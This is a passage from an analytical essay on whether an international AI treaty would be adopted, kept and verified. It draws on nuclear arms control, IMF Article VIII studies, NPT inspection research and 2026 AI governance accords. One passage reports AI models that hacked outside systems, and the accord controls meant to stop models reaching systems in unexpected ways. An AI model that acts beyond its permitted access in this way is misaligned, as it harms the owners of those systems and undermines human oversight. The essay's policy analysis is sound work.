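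The superpowers complied well with the test ban; neither resumed testing in the atmosphere. Its effectiveness depends on which risk is considered. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not join and kept testing above ground. It did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing, nearly all of them underground.

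It is unclear how much of this the Cuban missile crisis caused. The test-ban talks went through three crises in three years, and the other two damaged them. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit collapsed, where leaders had hoped to advance the ban. In the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union ended an informal moratorium and resumed testing. Someone who starts with successful treaties and looks back for a crisis will find Cuba but miss the other two.

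By 1963 there were also other reasons for a test ban. The public had worried about fallout since the mid-1950s, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to seek better relations with the West. Kennedy's letter and the hotline are good evidence that the crisis influenced what the leaders did next, but they cannot show whether a test ban would have come in 1964 without it. One case is also not enough to estimate a figure such as the rise in adoption from 0.10 to 0.60 in the crisis-and-calm model. That would require comparing quieter years with a list of similar crises, chosen without regard to what followed them. Some quieter years also produced treaties, such as 1972, when the first agreements limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons followed no comparable scare.

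### How a crisis can lower the chances

A crisis can lead governments to race. After the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. Over the following years, the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its nuclear missile force. An AI incident would be especially likely to have this effect if each government blamed the other, as might happen after a cyberattack by an AI agent of disputed origin. Even without such an incident, cooperation and rivalry can increase at the same time. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

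Rules written in a hurry tend to address the accident that has just happened. The Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986. Five months later, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. They adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no compulsory inspections. A forecaster would have been right to count the 1986 convention as a successful adoption, but the convention did little to make another meltdown less likely.

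Alarm can also fade before anyone has tested compliance. American public worry about nuclear war fell steeply after 1963, perhaps partly because the test ban reassured people. If a treaty eases the fears that produced it, adoption can weaken the later links. In the crisis-and-calm model, suppose a crisis still raised adoption to 0.60, but compliance, detection and effectiveness had returned to their calm values by the time they mattered. The chance of success would then be 0.017, compared with 0.053 if the alarm lasted and 0.025 from multiplying the original averages.

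The crisis may also come too late. Negotiators who took four years to agree on a cap would miss the deadline, and might find that the cap had lost much of its force. If computing needs fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a cap whose number stayed fixed during the talks would be 81 times looser by the end. In the worst case, the crisis is itself the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

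### Shocks that break agreements already in force

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It came into force in February 2011, and inspections continued until the Covid pandemic halted them in March 2020. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Russia said it would stay within the warhead limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

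The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 broke down in a different order. Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment of uranium and admit IAEA inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In May 2018, a little over two years after the limits took effect, the United States withdrew under a new president and reimposed sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and cut back the inspectors' access in February 2021. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

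A war damaged one agreement and an election the other. Neither breakdown began because inspectors had caught a party exceeding the limits, but in both cases compliance and detection then worsened together. A forecaster who estimates these two links from a treaty's good years will overestimate both, because those years contain no such shock.

New START is also evidence against the idea that fear reliably leads governments to accept inspectors. The invasion of Ukraine made nuclear war a more pressing worry than it had been for decades, but the inspections never resumed. The effect seems to depend on what governments fear. Most crises produce some fear of the weapons, which gives both sides a reason to cooperate, and some fear of the other side, which gives each a reason to hide what it has.

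The terms of exit affect how a shock plays out. Treaties usually let a party withdraw after a notice period, and Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to match the leaders, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months. This notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements compared by other researchers. A short notice period probably makes it easier for states to join, but it also means that a few months of bad relations between Washington and Beijing could end the agreement.

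### What governments and companies accepted in 2026

The year's AI failures are a small test of whether alarm leads to binding terms. In February the United States publicly opposed international control. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of its delegation's remarks in New Delhi. MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration stressed voluntary measures led by industry.

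By September there had been the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, including OpenAI models that hacked outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The US government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and on the day it was signed the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

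The accord has since become more specific. In early December the companies promised to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls also follow the pattern of rules written to prevent the last accident. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible response to models that hacked outside systems, but it would not limit how capable the next models become.

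The US government has also sought to examine models before their release, which is closer to inspection. By May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to share early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In June, an executive order called for a framework giving the government up to thirty days' access before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). These steps came before the September accord, much as the test-ban talks came before the Cuban crisis. Outsiders cannot easily judge how intrusive the reviews are, because the framework was confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

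The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November, has more international support but lacks the states that matter most for a treaty. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a later list of nine companies and nine governments, with Britain and Japan added. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

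Some of the declaration's language is strong. Signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, and developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. But the declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices. On incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version of the same sentence omits the word.

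Talks between the United States and China went further than the February position suggested. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the presidents met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The planned channel for AI incidents resembles the 1963 hotline, as does the faster work on military crisis communications that Wu also reported. Accounts differ on how firm the agreement was. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the incident mechanism as something the governments would discuss, and quotes the US trade representative as saying the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". In Shenzhen in November, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance, and discussed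 superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how humans would stay in charge of major decisions involving military AI.

| | Participants | Reported limit on training | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | None | Auditors that the companies hire |
| US–China talks | Both governments | None | None announced |
| Paris Call | Neither the United States nor China | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

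None of the three would count as adoption of the kind of treaty MIRI proposes. They do suggest that a year of incidents can make governments and companies more willing to talk, share information and accept auditors they choose themselves. It is uncertain whether the incidents caused even that much. The November summit was the presidents' third of the year and also dealt with tariffs, farm purchases and oil shipments, so it might have produced a statement on AI anyway. The companies had their own reasons to sign a light accord, since it might head off stricter laws. The incidents were also far smaller than the disasters people usually have in mind when they predict that a crisis will produce a treaty, so the weak response is limited evidence of what would follow something much worse.

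It is also hard to tell whether 2026 brought a risk awareness moment at all. By Guest's definition, such a moment makes extreme measures possible but not inevitable, so one could have happened without leading to a treaty. If forecasters call a year alarming only when strong measures follow, alarm will appear to produce strong measures every time. To use the idea in a forecast, they would have to measure alarm separately and in advance, for example from opinion polls, government budgets and what officials say in private. They could then check how often binding limits follow, and count agreements to admit inspectors separately from agreements to talk.

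## Which states join, and what their compliance shows

States that join a treaty usually keep its rules. This record seems to support a high estimate for the compliance link, though it covers only states that chose to join. A treaty may attract states that already meant to behave as it requires (screening), or it may change what its parties do (constraining). Both processes produce a high compliance rate, but only constraining adds to the treaty effect, the difference between what states do under the treaty and what they would have done without it.

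### Who accepts inspectors

Intrusive inspection is a risk even for an honest government, because inspectors may see military and commercial secrets. A government that plans to cheat risks more, since inspectors may also find the forbidden programme. An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects which states join. Suppose that every state gains 10 from joining, through benefits such as technology and better standing, and loses 4 by hosting inspectors. Inspectors catch a cheating state with probability 0.4, and a state they catch loses 20. States differ only in v, the value they would get from the forbidden programme.

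- If v is zero or negative, the state joins and complies, but it would have refrained anyway.
- If v is between 0 and 6, the state joins and gives up the programme, because membership is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Here the treaty constrains.
- If v is above 6, the state stays out. Joining and cheating would bring it 6 + v − 0.4 × 20 = v − 2, which is less than the v it gets outside.

Every member of this treaty complies, but nobody could tell from the compliance record whether the treaty had a large effect or none. The effect depends on how many members had a positive v.

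A state can have a high v without planning aggression. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* argues that an insecure external environment prevents or delays ratification of treaties that restrict such weapons. Governments that feel threatened have more to lose by giving up a weapon, so a treaty's members will tend to be the states that had little to lose by accepting its limits.

### A worked example with two kinds of state

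In practice some members cheat and some outsiders refrain. Consider 100 invented states, half of them restrained and half tempted.

| | Restrained | Tempted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of joining | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of complying as a member | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of refraining without the treaty | 90% | 20% |

The treaty gets 60 members, 45 restrained and 15 tempted, which comply 86 percent of the time on average. If all 100 states had joined, compliance would have been 77.5 percent. Selection therefore raises the compliance rate by almost nine points without changing how any state behaves.

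The 40 non-members are mostly tempted states, and only 28.75 percent of them refrain. The rate among members is 57.5 points higher, but the treaty accounts for only 13.75 points of that gap, because 72.5 percent of members would have refrained without it. The other 43.75 points come from differences between the two groups that existed before the treaty, so an analyst who credited the whole gap to the treaty would overstate its effect. If every state had joined, the treaty effect would have averaged 22.5 points.

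Compliance and the treaty effect can therefore move in opposite directions. If diplomats persuaded 60 percent of the tempted states to join instead of 30 percent, compliance would fall from 86 to 81 percent, while the treaty effect on members would rise from 13.75 to 19 points. Anyone who looked only at the compliance rate would wrongly conclude that the treaty was getting weaker.

The four-link forecast should use the higher compliance figure, because compliance is conditional on adoption. The product is harder to interpret, because effectiveness compares keeping the rules with no restraint at all. In the running example, adoption has a probability of 0.20, compliance given adoption can be as high as 0.80, and the rules halve the risk. Leaving detection aside, futures with a treaty then contribute a cut of 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.08 in the unrestrained risk. If states would have observed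 the same limits anyway in 60 percent of the futures with a treaty, 0.06 of that cut would have happened without one. The full 0.08 is relevant to estimating how much danger lies ahead, but a government deciding whether the negotiations are worthwhile needs the remaining 0.02, which is the part due to the treaty.

### High compliance with shallow treaties

In the early 1990s a group of legal scholars and political scientists observed that states mostly comply with their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They attributed most violations to unclear texts, weak administrations or changes that governments could not control, and concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but disputed that enforcement therefore matters little.

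In one story, a school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so the board member decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States choose treaties similarly, and few governments will spend years negotiating rules they expect to see broken.

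A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. Downs and colleagues illustrate why depth matters with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if each country expects the other to respond to a violation by abandoning the deal for two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating requires longer punishments. Even the threat of abandoning the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If governments are unwilling to punish violations, they will sign shallow treaties, and compliance will be high.

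Many of the American and Soviet arms agreements fit this pattern. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Similarly, most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

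Deeper treaties have a more mixed record. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The rules on oil tankers are a counterexample. From 1954 to 1978, tankers commonly discharged several times more oil than the rules allowed. Governments then required expensive separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though the new rule was more demanding than the old one, so high compliance doesn't prove that a treaty is shallow.

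Measuring a treaty's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it, and Downs and colleagues admit that their guesses are crude. They assume either that the situation at signature would have continued or that the trend leading up to it would have. Both assumptions can understate depth if states start cutting early because they expect the treaty. They can also overstate it. The START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union, whose earlier behaviour supplies the comparison, ceased to exist in the year it was signed, so some of those cuts might have happened anyway. The study also relies on a modest number of cases. It shows that a good average compliance rate is weak evidence about demanding treaties, but it does not show that treaties fail to work.

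### The dispute over Article VIII

A treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives researchers a better chance to separate screening from constraining. States that accept its Article VIII promise not to restrict ordinary cross-border payments, such as those for imports. A state can belong to the IMF for decades before accepting the article, so some members have made the promise and others have not. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated, after controlling for economic conditions, that the promise made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

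von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 percent, and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 percent. This raw gap of 50 points is the real counterpart of the 57.5 points in the invented example. Much of it existed before anyone signed. Among states that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signature. IMF staff encouraged members to sign once they had lifted their restrictions, and generally did not let them sign earlier.

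Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Controlling for age and weight would not help if the patients who chose it also differed in unmeasured ways. For Article VIII, the unmeasured factor might be a government's commitment to open markets, which would lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Von Stein used a selection model, which jointly estimates whether states sign, when signatories impose restrictions, and when non-signatories do. The model allows the unmeasured causes of signing to correlate with the unmeasured causes of restricting. Among signatories the estimated correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led states to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict payments.

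After correcting for selection, signatories in their first year without restrictions were 13 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to bring them back, and in later years signing made almost no difference. Von Stein attributed 31 to 95 percent of the standard estimate to selection, and concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for states that were already likely to comply.

In reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue on theoretical grounds in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Ratification is politically difficult, so mostly governments that intend to comply will ratify. When conditions later change, even those governments may be tempted to impose restrictions, but a signatory has staked its reputation and will try harder than a similar non-signatory to avoid them. Evidence of screening therefore does not rule out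 constraint.

They also disagree about why restrictions fell before signature. If a government lifted restrictions early because it planned to sign, the improvement is part of the treaty's effect. Von Stein had anticipated this argument. A government concerned about its reputation should behave at least as well after signing, but restrictions were rarest in the year of signature and became somewhat more common about two years later. States that eventually signed had also behaved differently from the others long before they were close to signing. These facts support the screening explanation, although some governments may have lifted restrictions partly because they planned to sign.

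Simmons and Hopkins argue that von Stein's estimator is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the true value as data accumulate. Von Stein's model included a variable equal to one in every year after a state signed. Only signatories can have that value, so the variable predicts signatory status perfectly for those years and the model has no best-fitting estimate. As a result, the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

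Simmons and Hopkins then ran von Stein's model with and without the correction for selection. The table shows by how many percentage points the promise reduced a state's probability of restricting payments.

| Years since the last restriction | Correction off | Correction on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

By this test, selection alone reduces the early effects by only three or four points. Most of the difference between 27 and 13 came from other choices, especially how each model accounts for the time since a state's last restriction. The effect, which von Stein claims soon disappears, falls sharply in the third row even with the correction off, so selection cannot be the main reason for the fall. But this test depends on the same estimator that Simmons and Hopkins call inconsistent. If they are right, the column with the correction on is unreliable,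 and the small difference between the columns cannot show that selection was unimportant.

Their preferred method, matching, avoids that estimator. They tried to match 66 countries that accepted Article VIII with countries that had not accepted it but had imposed restrictions equally often in the previous four years and seemed about as likely to sign. The matching also accounted for signs of political will, such as open capital markets and membership of the world trade system. Between 42 and 47 of the signatories had a good match. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature (95 percent confidence interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the following year (3.9 to 43.1).

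Matching works only if the researchers have measured everything important that affects both signing and compliance. In the invented example, an analyst who knew whether each state was restrained or tempted could compare members with non-members of the same type and recover the true effect of 13.75 points. If the analyst classified only 80 percent of states correctly, the same method would give 48.9 points. At 95 percent accuracy, it would still give 29 points, more than twice the true effect. The errors matter so much because restrained non-members are rare, so a few tempted states mislabelled as restrained can dominate the comparison group.

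The matched estimates for Article VIII may suffer from the same problem. Suppose a new finance minister decides to open the economy and, within a year, lifts the restrictions and accepts Article VIII. Nothing in the previous four years would reflect that decision, so the matching method would attribute the change to the treaty. The confidence intervals also include both small and very large effects. The evidence does indicate that screening was substantial, since all the disputed estimates are well below the raw gap of 50 points. Article VIII probably also constrained some governments for a year or two.

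### What the nuclear treaties add

An AI treaty would resemble a nuclear agreement more than a promise about payments, because it would restrict something that governments may see as vital to their security. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that the NPT has more than 190 signatories, that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This record could be due entirely to which states joined, if nearly all of them never wanted the weapons.

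Of 13 statistical studies of the NPT's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The same article explains why the effect is hard to measure. Some governments joined with no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but gave in to pressure from allies or to the offer of civilian nuclear technology. Elsewhere, a government joined sincerely, but its successors regretted it and found that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. All of these governments have a reason to claim they never wanted the weapons, so researchers cannot safely sort them by what they say.

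In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the strongest attempt so far to separate the NPT's effect from differences between the states that join and those that don't. They estimated each country's probability of ratifying the treaty in a given year and compared members with non-members that had similar probabilities. By their estimate, a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. If those rates stayed constant, about half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years, compared with 11 percent of members.

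Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how large an unmeasured factor's influence would have to be to reverse their finding, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. That makes it less likely that the NPT had no effect. The test gives less support to the estimated size of the effect, because a weaker hidden factor could still exaggerate it. The most obvious candidate is a secret wish for nuclear weapons, which would make a country less likely to join and more likely to pursue a weapons programme. Because so few countries have sought nuclear weapons, reclassifying a few cases can also change the results. A reasonable reading is that the NPT has both screened states and constrained them, but nobody has established how much it has done of each.

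Inspection is a finer test, because NPT members can accept different amounts of it. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and information. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both the protocol and the standard inspection agreement in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the standard agreement, and four had neither: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

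Nobody suspects those four of hiding a bomb programme. They show that a state may stay out of an inspection agreement because it has little to inspect and few officials to handle the paperwork. States with more to inspect were more likely to accept the protocol. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reported that 55 of the 62 NPT members without nuclear weapons but with significant nuclear activities had signed it by March 2011, or almost 90 percent, compared with two-thirds of all NPT parties. If states refused mainly because they wanted to hide something, those with significant nuclear activities should have been less likely to sign.

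The few refusals among states with significant activities matter more than the average. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, counted about half a dozen states with nuclear assets that opposed the protocol. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023), Brazil rejects the view, common among American allies, that the protocol is an "integral part" of the inspection system. Brazil also wants to protect the technology in its uranium enrichment plant, and it already accepts joint inspections with Argentina. Egypt has long objected to further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. Neither position is good evidence of a plan to cheat, although a government with such a plan might give the same reasons.

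Membership can also depend on persuasion. Gibbons (2022), in *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*, studies American efforts to persuade Japan and Indonesia, which accepted the protocol, and Egypt, which did not. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, groups the explanations for joining nuclear treaties into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits of membership, and domestic politics, and says that researchers still cannot decide between them. A state's reason for joining affects how much its membership should raise a forecast of compliance. A state that values the restraint will probably comply, while one that joins to please an ally may stop complying when the ally loses interest. The treaty may still change the second state's behaviour more, because that state did not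 join for the sake of the restraint.

Screening can be useful even when it changes no member's behaviour. Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, points out that a single treaty only divides states into members and non-members, while a series of increasingly demanding agreements reveals how much inspection each state will tolerate. The nuclear system offers seven combinations, from no inspection agreement to the standard agreement with the Additional Protocol. Other governments can use each state's choice to decide whom to watch. An AI agreement with optional levels of inspection could provide similar information, though a forecaster would have to avoid assuming that all members behave as well as those at the top level.

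### Cheats that join and reckless states that stay out

Screening works only if a dishonest state expects inspectors to catch it. In the earlier example, if the chance of detection fell from 0.4 to 0.1, joining and cheating would be worth 6 + v − 2 = v + 4. That is always better than staying out, and better than complying when v is above 2. The states that most want the forbidden programme would then join and cheat, because they would get the same membership benefits as honest states at little extra risk.

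The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the governments that held its official text, yet it secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspections, so the Soviet Union risked little by signing, and its programme may have been more valuable because it knew that rivals had disarmed. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections, but in the 1980s it carried out some of its weapons work next to buildings that the inspectors visited.

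Membership may also make other states more lenient. Kaplow found that among states that sought nuclear weapons, those whose record of joining agreements suggested stronger support for nonproliferation were less likely to face economic sanctions or attacks on their nuclear sites. Other governments may be right to assume that such states are easier to persuade. But a government that learned of this pattern could join several agreements to protect itself before starting to cheat. Adoption would then lower the probability of compliance instead of raising it.

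Compliance rates also leave out the states that never joined. In the two-type example, 45 of the 100 states would run the forbidden programme if there were no treaty. With 60 members and 86 percent compliance, about 37 states still run it, and 28.5 of those are non-members. The treaty has therefore reduced the number of programmes by only 18 percent. If every state had joined, the compliance rate would have been lower, but the number of programmes would have fallen by half.

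This calculation treats every programme as equally dangerous, which may overstate the treaty's benefit. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. With AI, the hold-out might be the government least worried about losing control of its systems, since it would see little reason to join. Members' restraint could make matters worse by raising the reward for continuing. If about eight of the 11.5 non-members that would otherwise have refrained started programmes as a result, the treaty's entire benefit in the example would be cancelled. A reckless state without advanced chips adds little risk at first, so non-members' share of the world's computing power is more informative than their number.

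### A treaty that needs two particular powers

Most of this evidence comes from comparing many states. MIRI's proposed treaty needs the United States and China in particular, and there is no group of similar powers to compare them with. Selection still applies across the ways the next few years might go, since the futures in which both governments sign will tend to be ones in which both already favour restraint.

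In the two-type example, suppose that each power is restrained in half of all futures and tempted in the other half, with the same chances of joining, complying and refraining as before. Their attitudes might be independent, or a common cause such as shared alarm might give both powers the same attitude in every future.

| | Independent attitudes | Shared attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 36.0% | 45.0% |
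| Both comply, if both have joined | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Both would have refrained anyway, in the same futures | 52.6% | 73.3% |
| Treaty effect | 21.8 points | 11.5 points |

Shared attitudes make adoption and joint compliance more likely, but they roughly halve the treaty effect, because the treaty then arises mostly in futures where it is least needed. A forecaster should not use the average compliance rates from the studies directly, because they describe individual members, while the compliance link requires every necessary party to keep the rules. In the table, individual compliance of 86 percent becomes joint compliance of 74 percent when attitudes are independent.

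The assumption about what each power would do anyway may be badly wrong for an AI race. Each government might be willing to stop if the other did, but not alone. If the two powers complied with a treaty in 85 percent of futures but would both have refrained without one in only 10 percent, the treaty effect would be 75 percentage points, even though neither had much desire to cheat. A treaty can therefore be deep, meaning that it greatly changes behaviour, and still need little punishment to hold. Downs and colleagues allow for such agreements, which mainly solve a coordination problem. Whether an AI treaty would be one depends, as it does after a crisis, on whether each government fears the technology more than it fears a rival developing it first.

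There is little record of great powers under inspection. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol for states without nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023) explains that the United States agreed to a version for itself in 1998 to show goodwill to the many states that had criticised the protocol during negotiations. Opposition in Congress and weak support within the administration delayed its entry into force until 2009, and it exempts activities that affect national security. The high acceptance rate among other countries is therefore poor evidence that the United States or China would open its most valuable data centres to a rival.

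The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy missiles they had already deployed, and both did so under inspection. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. This is one case of a deep treaty that held for many years and then failed, but the Cold War ended during those years, so it is hard to say how much the treaty itself changed what the two countries did.

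Without a comparison group, a forecaster can still use Downs and colleagues' approach and ask how far the treaty text departs from what each government was already doing. MIRI's training cap is deep by that standard, because it is below the size of runs that developers have already carried out. The Paris Call's request that developers support independent evaluation is shallow, because it is in keeping with existing practices, so good compliance with it would be weak evidence of compliance with a cap. For terms between those extremes, the best evidence would be chip orders, data centre plans and research budgets from before the negotiations. If both countries had already started to cut these for their own reasons, a forecaster should raise the estimate of compliance and lower the estimate of the treaty's effect.

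Signature is also better evidence about the governments that sign than about their successors. Von Stein concluded that if the conditions that led a state to accept Article VIII changed, the commitment appeared to do little to keep the state compliant. Simmons and Hopkins would argue that it does more. But even their matched estimates cover only the year of signature and the year after, while the compliance link in an AI forecast covers five years, which include at least one American presidential election. A forecaster who raises the estimate because both powers have signed should therefore apply most of the increase to the first year or two.

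## How verification affects compliance and membership

The four-link forecast counts a treaty as a failure whenever its inspections are weak, even if every party keeps the rules. It also places inspection after adoption and compliance, although governments consider inspections when deciding whether to join and whether to cheat. Detection therefore needs a different place in the calculation.

### Two ways for the rules to hold

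The parties may simply comply. Or one of them may cheat, and the others may catch it and stop it before it does damage. If c is the probability of compliance, d the probability that inspectors catch a cheat in time, and r the probability that the response then works,

P(rules hold) = c + (1 − c) × d × r

With c = 0.7, d = 0.6 and r = 0.5, compliance contributes 0.70 and successful responses contribute 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, for a total of 0.79. Multiplying compliance by detection gives only 0.42, because it leaves out the 9 percent of futures in which a response stops a violation and the 28 percent in which everyone complies even though inspections would have missed a violation.

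In the running example, compliance and detection each have a probability of 0.50. If responses to detected cheating work half the time, the rules hold with probability 0.625 instead of 0.25, and the treaty's chance of success rises from 0.025 to 0.0625. Most of the increase comes from counting the rules as holding when nobody cheats, even if inspection is poor.

In the formula, d is the chance of catching a state that has decided to cheat. Such a state will cheat where and when it expects inspectors to miss it, so d is probably lower than the inspectors' average detection rate. The chance that the response works, r, needs its own estimate. The response might work because the cheat backs down under pressure, or because the other parties resume their own research quickly enough to keep up. If r is zero, the formula reduces to c, and catching a cheat adds nothing directly to the treaty's chance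 of success.

The simple product would be more accurate if honest parties kept the rules only while they could see others keeping them. In the first example, suppose that honest parties abandon the treaty whenever inspection is too weak to reassure them. The rules then no longer hold in the 28 percent of futures that had compliance but poor inspection, so the probability that they hold falls to 0.51.

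### How detection deters cheating

Suppose a state gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 3 if inspectors catch it. If the probability of being caught is d, the state's expected gain from cheating is (1 − d) − 3d = 1 − 4d, which is positive only when d is below 0.25. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the gain were 10 instead of 1, inspectors would have to catch about 77 percent of cheating to deter the state. A government may value cheating this highly if it expects secret AI research to give it a lasting lead over its rival.

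The threshold doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 if other governments punish only half of the cheats that inspectors catch. If inspectors instead wrongly accuse honest states 10 percent of the time, and other governments punish those states as cheats, complying has an expected loss of 0.3, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.325.

Better inspection deters cheating, so it raises the probability of compliance, c, as well as the probability of detection, d. The effect on c depends on how close d is to the threshold at which the state stops cheating. For the state that gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 3 if caught, raising d from 0.2 to 0.3 makes it comply, while raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 has no effect because it already complies. A forecaster seldom knows how much a government would gain by cheating, so the forecast of c should rise gradually with d instead of jumping at a single threshold.

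### Why weak inspection can produce a good record

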